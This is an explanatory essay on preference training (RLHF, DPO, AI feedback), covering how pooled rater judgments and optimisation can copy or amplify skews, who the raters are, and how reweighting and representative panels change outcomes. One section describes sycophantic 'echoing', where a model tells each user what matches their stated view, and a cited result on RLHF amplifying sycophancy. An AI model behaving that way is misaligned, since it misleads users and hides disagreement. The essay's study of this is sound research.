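# Does training language models on pooled human preferences reproduce society's flaws?

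## How preference training works and what would count as reproducing a flaw

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model on people's judgments of its answers. A language model starts out as a base model, trained only to predict text, and may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Developers therefore pay raters to say which of two answers is better, train a second model to predict those choices, and adjust the language model until its answers score well on the second model. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it at OpenAI to a broad range of everyday requests, turning the base model GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment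 in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes RLHF as the leading AI companies' primary strategy for making models controllable and aligning them with human values.

Raters disagree, and preference training combines their judgments into one score. This raises the worry that a model trained this way picks up the flaws of the societies and organisations behind the judgments: the dominance of majorities or elites, political polarisation, and institutions that fail the people they answer to. Whether it does depends a good deal on what counts as picking up a flaw and on which step of the process one looks at.

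### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose someone types: "Should I give money to people who beg on my street?"

Before raters compare any answers, they write example answers to prompts, and the base model learns to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose about 40 contractors to write and later rate answers, and used about 13,000 prompts at the imitation stage. The resulting model, called the reference model, is the starting point for the later stages of training.

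The reference model then answers the same prompt several times. The answers differ because the model picks its words at random, according to probabilities it has learned. One advises giving cash, and another advises giving to a shelter instead. Raters then rank the answers. Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between four and nine answers at once, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. Their raters were a small team with common instructions and a shared chat room, yet they agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. The training procedure therefore has to handle conflicting judgments.

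What it does is fit a reward model, which gives any answer a single number. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$. The odds of preferring $y_1$ are therefore $e$ raised to the reward gap. If 60 raters in 100 prefer the shelter answer, the odds are 1.5 and the reward model should learn a gap of $\ln 1.5$, about 0.41. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to both rewards doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues therefore set the zero by convention, at the average score of the raters' own example answers.

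The 60–40 split might come from a hundred people who all find the choice close, or from sixty who are sure of one answer and forty who are sure of the other. The reward gap is 0.41 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish between them. As Conitzer and colleagues point out, the method assumes that everybody's choices reflect one true reward, apart from noise. When the raters really do differ, fitting that reward amounts to an implicit and rather opaque vote.

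Next comes optimisation. The model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and score) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is reliable only on answers that resemble the ones raters saw, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

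In this expression $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the answers $\pi$ produces, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The optimisation pressure is $\beta$, and a larger value gives the penalty less weight. (Rafailov and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues use $\beta$ for the inverse, so in their papers a larger value means weaker pressure.) The penalty also preserves variety, because without it the model could end up producing only a single high-reward answer.

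The problem has an exact solution, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write as

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\;e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

The solution $\pi^{*}$ gives each answer the reference model's probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$ and divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of these products over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. This maximizes the objective because the objective can be rewritten as a constant minus $1/\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^{*}$, and that divergence is smallest, at zero, when the two are equal.

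In an example with invented numbers, the begging question has only two possible answers. The reference model gives each answer half the time, and the reward gap is 0.41. At $\beta = 1$ the odds of the shelter answer rise by a factor of 1.5, so the trained model gives it 60% of the time, which happens to match the share of raters who chose it. At $\beta = 5$, with the same rater choices, the factor is $1.5^5$, about 7.6, and the model gives the shelter answer 88% of the time.

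If the reference model never gives an answer, the trained model won't give it either, however high its reward. Shapira and colleagues also prove that training makes a trait such as length, flattery or a political lean more common exactly when the trait correlates positively with the weight $e^{\beta r}$ among the reference model's own answers to a prompt. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the size of the shift scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers with the trait before training. Training can therefore shift a model a long way on a question where its answers were divided, but hardly at all where they nearly all agreed. They conclude that optimisation amplifies biases without creating them, and that the source must lie in the reward, either because of the raters or because of the reward model's errors in representing their preferences. Real training algorithms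 only approximate this idealised weighting, and only if they run long enough on a flexible enough model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same solution in fewer steps. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward and got $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(\pi^{*}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since Bradley–Terry uses only differences in reward, this term cancels. A developer can then train the language model directly on the comparisons, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning loop, which saves a lot of engineering. DPO does not address disagreement among raters, because it uses the same comparisons and the same Bradley–Terry assumption.

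AI feedback uses a model instead of human raters to judge answers. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trained an assistant without any human labels for harmful answers. A model compared two answers using a few written principles, and its preference between them became the training signal for the reward model. For those questions, the people who write the principles replace the raters as the source of human judgment. Conitzer and colleagues ask who gets a say in the principles and how to combine their views, so the aggregation problem recurs when the principles are chosen.

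### How much still depends on human comparisons

The objection that human comparisons are obsolete by 2026 is partly right. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) calls reinforcement learning on automatically checked or rubric-graded tasks a standard stage of post-training, which covers all tuning after text prediction. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), on another model in NVIDIA's open family, lists even chat and safety among the environments for its "verifiable" rewards stage, alongside mathematics and code. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Lambert attributes the shift to cost and speed, and to the arrival of GPT-4-level models reliable enough to supervise others. But he adds that synthetic data has not replaced human data uniformly across the process.

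In other Nemotron recipes, human preferences enter through the data used to train a reward model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning about two answers before scoring them. The developers trained this reward model on HelpSteer3 (a public set of human comparisons), votes from Arena (a website where visitors compare chatbots), and synthetic safety data. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reuses that data and the same kind of reward model. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the developers added newer human comparisons, used the reward model throughout the main reinforcement learning stage, and finished with a separate stage of RLHF alone.

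Rubrics can conceal the same dependence on preference data. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) covers tasks where nobody can check an answer against a known truth. It trains one model to write grading criteria and another to apply them, and rewards both for predicting which answer a preference dataset marks as better. The preferences still guide the model trained with these rubrics, but less directly.

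Companies with closed models disclose less. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions workers who help through "preference selection", and describes post-training as a whole as aiming for the values in a written constitution. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used during reinforcement learning, and allows for training on chats that users have flagged with the thumbs buttons. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists data that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. None of these passages gives a proportion. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it.

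So human comparisons are still in use, but their share is unknown. That share may matter less than where the comparisons are used. A unit test can settle whether code runs, but no comparable test settles whether to give money to beggars, and Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that people turn to preferences when there is no right answer. On contested questions, the reward has to come from somebody's preference, whether a rater's, a user's or one built into a judge model. A modest set of comparisons used to train a judge can influence every score the judge gives afterwards. Shapira and colleagues attribute bias in a checkable reward to a badly specified check, while they treat bias in a learned reward as a statistical trace of the people who gave the feedback.

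### Copying, amplifying, entrenching

A trained model copies a skew when its answers show it about as strongly as the source did. In the begging example, 60% of raters preferred the shelter answer and the model at $\beta = 1$ gave it 60% of the time. A model amplifies a skew when its answers show it more strongly than the source did, as at $\beta = 5$, where the model almost always gave the answer that a modest majority of raters preferred. Better raters would help with a copied skew, but if the optimisation exaggerates the raters' preferences, even a perfectly representative panel would produce a lopsided model.

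Preference training can also reduce a flaw. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but did not improve significantly on two benchmarks of social bias. Any test should allow for the possibility that training reduces a flaw, and that it affects different flaws in the same model differently.

A skew is entrenched if it is hard to correct afterwards. Preference training could entrench a skew because, as Ouyang and colleagues note, collecting comparisons and optimising the model can alternate, with new comparisons drawn from the current best model. Lambert reports that comparisons on answers from the model's own family are particularly important for effective training. But if the cash answer has dropped to one in a thousand, a rater who would prefer it will almost never see it, and the next round of data will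 contain little to bring it back. This is an inference from the procedure and would need an experiment to confirm. Researchers could change the raters or their instructions, retrain, and see whether removing the skew takes much more data than producing it did. If one fresh batch of comparisons removes a large skew, the skew is not entrenched, at least technically, though it may be entrenched in another way if nobody with the power to order that batch has a reason to.

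### Four things called polarisation

Critics use the word for at least four properties of models, and each needs its own measurement.

| Property | What happens to the begging question | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| One-sidedness | Nearly every answer advises against cash | Average position of the answers, against that of a population |
| Erased disagreement (homogenisation) | Everyone gets the same answer, possibly a careful middle one | Spread of the answers, against the spread of people's views |
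| Echoing (a form of sycophancy) | Users who sound generous get a yes, users who sound sceptical get a no | How far the answer changes with the user's stated view |
| Rival models | One company's model favours giving, a competitor's opposes it, and each attracts its own public | Differences between models, and who uses which |

Erased disagreement is close to the opposite of polarisation. If a model gives one view where people hold several, it will pull them toward a common position, if it influences them at all. That may be bad for other reasons (the common position could be wrong, or belong to an elite), but a critic who accuses a model of both flattening opinion and driving people apart needs to explain how it does both. Erased disagreement can, however, overlap with one-sidedness. A model that takes the same side every time has both flaws, and both the average and the spread of its answers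 will look wrong.

Echoing is easy to miss. If a model agrees with every user in a town where half the people favour giving cash, its answers split evenly across all conversations, so the average sits in the middle and the spread looks healthy. Only a test that puts the same question to the model from different users will detect the problem. Even that test fails when the division is between rival models, because each model may answer every user consistently. Conitzer and colleagues warn in a position paper, without presenting data, that ad hoc ways of combining feedback could create a basis for conflict between groups of people or the AI systems that represent them.

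All four are facts about models, whereas polarisation ordinarily means that people's opinions move toward opposed extremes or that opposing camps grow more hostile. A one-sided model might persuade its users, bore them, or lead them to switch to a competitor. Measuring the model's answers can't show which of these happens, so finding out requires a study of users.

### Three things called institutional dysfunction

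Even when raters are attentive and their instructions are clear, a bad rule for combining their choices can give poor results. To check for this, one can apply a different rule to the same comparisons and see whether the winning answers change.

Poorly run rating work is a separate problem. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, lists tired raters whose judgments may degrade over a long session, and raters who choose strategically because certain response patterns benefit them. If raters never made a considered judgment, no voting rule can recover one. Researchers can check for this problem by having rested, better-briefed people judge the same pairs again.

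Capture occurs when the people who write the instructions or the constitution serve some interest other than that of the people the model affects. It can occur even when raters follow the instructions conscientiously and the rule combines their choices correctly. Statistics on agreement won't reveal it, so the evidence has to come from documents and lines of authority that show who can change the target and who can make them change it.

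All of these failures can occur without a flawed society, just as a badly designed ballot can produce bad results in a contented town. Finding one shows a fault in the organisation that trains the model. Showing that the model reproduces a fault of the wider society also requires finding the same fault in that society and a path by which it entered the model.

### The two comparisons a verdict needs

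The first comparison is with the model before preference training. Base models learn from internet text, which has its own skews, so a slant in the finished model isn't evidence about RLHF unless someone has also measured that slant in an earlier version. In InstructGPT, the contractors who ranked answers also wrote examples for the imitation stage, so the reference model already carried some of their habits. Comparing the finished model with the reference model isolates the effect of the preference comparisons, while comparing it with the base model captures the effect of all post-training. In newer recipes that use a preference-trained judge throughout reinforcement learning, such as Nemotron 3 Super's, there may be no single saved version of the model that separates learning from preferences from learning to solve checkable tasks.

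The second comparison is with a stated human population, and "society" is too vague to serve as one. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligned the model to "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". They also split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and predicted the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% on raters the reward models had learned from. That is decent evidence against overfitting to individuals but little evidence about anyone outside one screened team, and they call for work on broader groups of users and on inputs where people disagree.

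The split of opinion in a population is the wrong standard for judging a model's answers to questions of fact. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should be able to identify the misconception, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Matching a population makes sense as a standard only where people can reasonably differ, and even there, anyone who uses it has to argue for it.

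With both comparisons, one can roughly divide the blame between the choice of raters and the optimisation. In the example about begging, with $\beta = 5$, an invented survey of the town finds that 55% favour giving cash. The reference model advises cash in 50% of its answers, 40% of raters prefer that advice, and the trained model gives it in 12% of its answers. Preference training therefore moved the model 38 points further from the town. Of the 43 points that now separate the model from the town, 15 come from using raters who differ from the townspeople and 28 from the optimisation going beyond the raters' preferences. This calculation treats a rater's choice between two texts as an opinion about begging, but a rater may prefer an answer because it is shorter, is kinder or follows the instructions.

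## Choosing the raters and recording who they are

In the begging example, 15 points of the 43-point gap between the trained model and the town came from raters whose views differed from the townspeople's. A developer can reduce this part of the error by hiring other raters or by correcting for the ones it already has. Correction is cheaper, but it requires a record of who gave each judgment, and developers rarely publish one.

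The choice of raters should depend on what the developer wants from them. A developer that wants raters to apply its own standards should hire people who share those standards. When a question has a correct answer, competence matters more than background. A sample of the public is necessary only if the model should reflect that public.

OpenAI and Anthropic selected raters differently in 2022. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of developers' published documentation about their models, reports that OpenAI screened InstructGPT's contractors mainly for agreement with its own researchers. Bai and colleagues, who built an early assistant at Anthropic, banned a few people for very poor data but did not filter for agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes them as choosing crowdworkers mainly for the "sophistication and variation" of their dialogues, and takes this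 as a sign that they wanted people good at thinking about complex questions. Neither company was trying to recruit a representative sample of the public, so it is a little unfair to fault their raters as unrepresentative, but nobody should cite the resulting models as reflecting public preferences.

### Who the raters have been

Ouyang and colleagues published a table of their contractors' demographics. *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024) reports that the largest ethnic group was Southeast Asian, at 52.6%, followed by White, at 31.6%. Chalkidis gives the first figure as the share based in Southeast Asia, which is a location rather than an ethnicity. About 75% were under 35, and 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. The ethnic percentages correspond to 10 and 6 people out of 19. Nineteen contractors also answered a satisfaction survey sent out with the demographic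 one, so the table probably leaves out about half of the team of 40.

Bai and colleagues recruited raters in the United States, first on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and later on the freelance site Upwork. Chalkidis reports that 68% of the raters were White, roughly 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a degree. Anthropic released the comparisons, which is more than most companies have done. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, count 169,352 comparisons from 115 people in that release, an average of nearly 1,500 each. They also list the data as not disaggregated, which presumably means an outsider can't tell what kind of person made a given choice.

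Two other early projects used different pools. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the 21 raters who answered an optional survey for OpenAI's work on summaries as varied but more likely to be White and American. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) reports that DeepMind's raters for the dialogue agent Sparrow all lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language, and that 81% were White. Its demographic tables cover age, gender, ethnicity, income, sexual orientation and education, but not politics, so nobody can use them to check whether the pool leaned left or right, the first thing a critic worried about polarisation would ask.

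After 2022 the companies disclosed less. Chalkidis reviewed documents for six model families from five companies, up to GPT-5 in August 2025, and found nothing on how OpenAI selected raters for GPT-4 or later models. Anthropic's documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 say that it works with several data work platforms, which manage the workers. Google's report on the first Gemini says that the company considers diversity of gender, age, race and ethnicity for "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", but doesn't say whether these include preference comparisons. In 2026, the passages on training data for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 identify contributors by role, which doesn't reveal their age, nationality or politics. Lambert still lists the demographics of the people who supply preference data as an open question in the field.

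None of this shows that current pools are skewed, since a company may keep excellent records and publish nothing, but outsiders can't check. By January 2024, people in 193 countries could give OpenAI feedback as users, which *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* treats as a significant gain in diversity. That doesn't settle much, because users choose whether to respond, and the number of countries doesn't show which users do.

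Academic research is only somewhat better documented. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers reported how raters were recruited for 90.4% of tasks, but gave their language proficiency for only 24.0%, and socio-demographic details were substantially underreported. The researchers also checked a separate set of 72 tasks by hand and found no report of the raters' political orientation for any of them. The audit covers all sorts of labelling, so it is indirect evidence about preference data, but it suggests that the field that trains the people who build these datasets hardly ever records raters' politics.

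A developer also chooses raters when it discards them. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent raters from existing feedback data. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, whereas removing pure noise should have left the averages roughly unchanged. A record of the raters should therefore include the ones the developer dropped.

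### What a skewed pool does, and how to undo it

Suppose a population is divided equally between two groups, X and Y, and 80% of X and 20% of Y prefer answer A to answer B. The population as a whole then splits 50–50. A developer hires 300 raters on a platform where people from X are more active, and ends up with 200 from X and 100 from Y.

| Group | Raters | Prefer A | Weight | Weighted raters | Weighted votes for A |
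|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 200 | 160 | 0.75 | 150 | 120 |
| Y | 100 | 20 | 1.5 | 150 | 30 |
| Total | 300 | 180 (60%) | | 300 | 150 (50%) |

The raw votes favour A by 60 to 40, although every rater answered honestly and the population has no overall preference. To correct this, the developer gives each rater a weight equal to their group's share of the population divided by its share of the raters. The weight is $0.5 \div (2/3) = 0.75$ for X and $0.5 \div (1/3) = 1.5$ for Y, and the weighted vote is even. In training, the developer can multiply each comparison's contribution to the reward model's error by its rater's weight. The reward gap between the answers then falls from 0.41 to zero before optimisation can exaggerate it.

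The correction slightly reduces precision, because a few people in Y now have large weights. By the usual formula for effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares), these 300 weighted raters give about as much precision as 267 unweighted ones.

Now suppose nobody recorded which group each rater belonged to. The developer has 180 votes for A and 120 for B. A balanced pool would produce the same totals if the population favoured A by 60 to 40, so the developer cannot tell from the votes whether the pool was balanced.

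A published summary of the pool is not enough to reweight the votes, because reweighting requires knowing which group each judgment came from. Suppose the developer knows that two thirds of the raters came from X, but not which votes were theirs. If 90% of X and nobody in Y chose A, the population's support for A is 45%. If 40% of X and everybody in Y chose A, it is 70%. Both cases fit the 180 votes. Demographic tables like the one for InstructGPT leave outsiders in this position, even when the tables are complete.

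The example is realistic. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of Malaysian youth in which 49% supported continued privileges for Bumiputera (the country's Malay and indigenous majority) and 48% preferred equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Among Malay respondents, 73% supported the privileges, while 65% of East Malaysians supported equal treatment. A rating company that happened to recruit only young Malays could report strong support for a policy that divides the country's young people almost evenly.

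Even with perfect records, weighting can't help a group with no raters. It also assumes that the raters from Y judge as other people in Y would, and people who do piecework online may be unusual in ways that no demographic form records. Chua and colleagues add that a diverse pool can still produce a reward model that reflects only one point of view, if the procedure reduces disagreement to a single score. In the example, reweighting corrects the average but doesn't help anyone who wanted to keep both answers.

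### Experiments that change the raters

The best-known test of how much these skews matter with real people and models uses the dataset that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. Two of the samples, from Britain and the United States, were supposed to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender but turned out somewhat skewed. The researchers could partly correct this afterwards because every rating links to a participant's profile.

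Participants in different places ranked the models differently. Relative to the overall ranking, Google's palm-2 fell four places among American participants, llama-7b fell seven in Asia, and mistral-7b rose seven in Africa. Some of this variation is chance. When Kirk and colleagues drew random groups of 100 people, the top ten models came out fairly close together, so a small panel could easily rank the wrong one first. Rankings also depended on the topic, with zephyr-7b doing well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly in unguided ones, and claude-2 showing the opposite pattern.

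They then tested how well a model chosen by one group of people suits another. Each panel chose the model its members rated highest on average, and the researchers measured that model's average rating in a wider population and how often people there would have picked it over the alternatives they saw. They repeated this with many random panels. Some panels were representative, with 10, 20, 50 or 100 members, and others consisted of 100 men, 100 white people or 100 people aged 45 and over.

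Smaller representative panels made worse choices than larger ones. In the United States, a panel of men also did worse for the population than a representative panel of the same size. Whatever standard of satisfaction one sets, the representative panel was at least as likely to meet it. White panels appeared to choose slightly better than representative panels for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't white. The overall average alone would therefore have made the white panels look better. No model suited everybody. The most popular one in the American sample had at most a 45% chance of being a person's favourite among the four on offer, compared with 25% for a model picked at random.

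This is solid evidence that the sample can change which model ranks highest. It is weaker evidence about training, because Kirk and colleagues compared finished models without tuning any. The models also date from 2023, their answers were limited to about 50 words, and the participants were English-speaking online workers who skewed White, Western and educated.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, trained models on ratings from different groups. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rate five answers to prompts about gender, on scales such as toxicity and emotional awareness. They built equal-sized training sets from the ratings of liberals and conservatives, White and Black raters, and women and men. They then used DPO to tune seven models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, separately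 on each set.

| Training sets compared | Measured on | Pooled difference |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Female minus male | Toxicity | −0.035 |

All three differences were statistically significant but modest, at between three and five percentage points on the scoring scale. Tuning on everybody's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with no tuning, which is about seven times the difference between tuning on women's ratings and tuning on men's. The comparisons are also extreme, since no company is likely to hire only liberals. If the effect grows in proportion to a group's share of the pool, moving from an even split to two thirds liberal would change emotional awareness by less than one percentage point. That proportionality is an assumption, and it may not hold under strong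 optimisation.

The experiment by Ali and colleagues shows that different groups' judgments affect a model differently, but it doesn't establish that liberals or White raters train better models. Ali and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to score emotional awareness, and its scores may reflect one group's idea of emotional awareness more than another's. They found 85% agreement between its scores and expert judgments, but the experts may have leaned toward one group's idea too. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 openly available models as judges of politeness, intimacy and offensiveness. Without demographic instructions, the models' judgments were closest to those of White, college-educated raters, though GPT-4o-mini wasn't among the models tested.

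### When the answers on offer are all alike

A representative panel can express a range of values only if the answers its members choose among do too. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers written to reflect different values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone who is grieving. Their choices varied widely within each country, but the 21 language models the researchers tested gave answers that, at least in English, leaned almost entirely toward secular over traditional values and toward self-expression over physical and economic security. In 60–80% of cases, a model that produced four answers to a prompt didn't produce even one on the traditional side, or one on the security side.

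To test whether this matters for training, the researchers took the prompts from PRISM and had a judge model play a rater who consistently favours one set of values, such as traditional ones. They then tuned two Llama models on the judge's choices. With ordinary candidate answers, whether from one model or from 21, the tuned models beat the originals about as often as chance would predict, so training had failed to pick up the simulated rater's clear preferences. When a single model instead wrote four answers at once, instructed to make them "represent diverse values", the tuned models won roughly 70–90% of the time. The same judge chose the training answers and scored the results, so the win rates are probably too high, but that would not easily explain the difference between the two kinds of candidates.

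Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The dataset includes subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity for every country, covering 2,215 raters. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so disagreement over one of these prompts has to come from the people. In PRISM, one person normally judged each prompt, so a difference between two groups might come from what they asked about.

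### Weak predictors of individuals

A good objection to focusing on demographics is that they are a poor guide to how any particular rater will judge. Occhipinti and colleagues cite work by Orlikowski and colleagues and by Sorensen and colleagues showing that demographic labels predict a rater's judgments worse than the rater's own past annotations or values do. Data from Ali and colleagues also support the objection, because most of the disagreement about toxicity remains among raters from the same group. Their measure of agreement within a group, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and it ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters.

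The mix of raters matters even though group membership explains so little, because a variable can be nearly useless for predicting individuals and still shift an average. In the two-group example, if the groups are equal in size and choices split evenly overall, group membership explains a share of the variance in individual choices equal to the square of the gap between the groups. Drawing two thirds of the raters from X produces an error of one sixth of the gap.

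| Gap between X and Y | Variance explained | Error in the pooled vote |
|---|---|---|
| 60 points (80% against 20%) | 36% | 10 points |
| 30 points (65% against 35%) | 9% | 5 points |
| 10 points (55% against 45%) | 1% | 1.7 points |

In the middle row, group membership leaves 91% of the variance unexplained, and a skewed pool still turns a tied question into a 55–45 majority. In the last row the objection looks right, at least for small projects. With 100 raters who each judge once, random error alone is about 5 points, so an error of 1.7 would vanish in it. But random error shrinks as the number of raters grows and the skew doesn't. At 10,000 raters the random error is half a point and the 1.7 is still there. (Asking the same 115 people for more comparisons doesn't count as growth, since it adds judgments without adding people.)

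Quotas are therefore useful only for making averages more representative. They remove skew in the attributes the developer thought to balance. They do very little to reduce random error when those attributes explain 1% of the variance, and they don't make one Black rater or one conservative representative of all the others. For contested political questions, setting quotas on political views makes more sense than using age and gender as proxies.

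Ordinary quotas would miss some differences between raters. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read the 1,500 free-text answers in which PRISM participants described how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the only value that at least a quarter of participants asked for. The 49% who did meant different things by it: some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale consider better sampling relatively straightforward compared with deciding what the feedback should measure. They are probably right, so it is odd that sampling is still so poorly documented.

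Developers should attach a pseudonymous identifier for the rater to every judgment and keep whatever the rater agrees to disclose about background, politics and values. The identifier matters most because it lets someone ask the raters a new question later if an unanticipated skew emerges. Political and ethnic data are sensitive, and Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against pressing researchers to collect them where this is unnecessary or unsafe. PRISM's standard demographic questions included a "prefer not to say" option. This leaves gaps in the record, but an incomplete record can still support a partial correction.

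## Instructing, paying and checking the raters

Even when the panel is well chosen, a company or its vendor writes the guidelines, tests applicants, sets the pay and pace, checks the work and decides how to handle disagreements. Any of these steps could bias the comparisons, and the reward model would learn the bias as a preference, because its training data contain only the choices. Most of the measurements come from related work, such as labelling text or checking AI suggestions, so they more often show what could go wrong in preference data than what did go wrong.

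### What the guidelines ask for

Guidelines define "better" for raters. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that InstructGPT's raters had to consider whether an answer was helpful, honest and harmless, and that the procedure then reduced all three to one reward. Raters can follow such an instruction carefully and still judge different things. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" means informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Each of these raters may be consistent, so asking them the same question twice wouldn't reveal the difference. Their disagreement would look like a conflict of values, even though a clearer instruction might remove it.

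Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale ran into a version of this problem when two people used the same codebook to label the values in a sample of PRISM participants' free-text answers. The two agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They seemed to disagree because each consistently read a few codes differently from the other.

The free-text answers also contain conditional wishes, which a rater can't express by choosing between two answers. Some participants wanted no abusive language unless the user asked for it, or a model that never sounds human "unless otherwise asked". The guidelines therefore have to set one default for everybody, and people disagree about the defaults. About 15% of participants mentioned how human-like the model should be, and of these 57% wanted it to seem human while 33% objected. Another 11% mentioned guardrails,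 the limits on what a model will discuss, with 65% of them in favour and 23% against. These were short, unprepared answers, so participants who didn't mention a subject may still care about it. But a company that writes a default on either subject into its guidelines makes the decision before raters compare any answers.

To measure how much the wording matters, a developer could split one pool of raters at random, give each half a different version of the guidelines, and train a reward model on each half's choices. Neither of these papers ran this experiment. They show that instructions can be read in different ways, but not how much a change of wording would affect a trained model.

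### Screening by agreement with staff

A screening test like OpenAI's, which favoured contractors who agreed with its researchers, selects careful readers but also people who share the researchers' opinions. Suppose half the applicants share those opinions and agree with the researchers on 80% of test items, while the other half agree on 60%. If the pass mark is 15 out of 20, about 80% of the first group pass and about 13% of the second. An evenly divided pool of applicants becomes a team split 86 to 14. Its members will also tend to agree with one another more than the applicants did, which would appear as an improvement in a quality report.

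The closest thing to a measurement is fairly reassuring. Ouyang and colleagues also hired contractors who had not taken the screening test or supplied any training data, and asked them to judge the finished models. They ranked the models much as the screened team did, and agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened team. However, both groups came from the same vendors, and people can rank models similarly overall while disagreeing on the few prompts that divide opinion.

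### Pay, pace and strain

Much of the public record on working conditions concerns people who label harmful material. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had used Kenyan workers on less than $2 an hour to make ChatGPT less toxic. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, summarise wider reporting on data work, which describes precarious contracts, high volumes of work, limited mental health support, and vendors that charge clients far more than they pay workers. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, add that all the major companies obscure how they collect feedback, arguably in part to avoid scrutiny of these conditions.

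These are wrongs to the workers whether or not the comparisons are accurate, but they aren't evidence that any model is biased. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that there is little direct evidence about the people who rank answers, and that public sources rarely show whether the same workers also label abuse. Decent pay doesn't guarantee good data either. Juzek and Ward paid participants an average of $15 an hour and still excluded 158 of 400 for failing attention checks.

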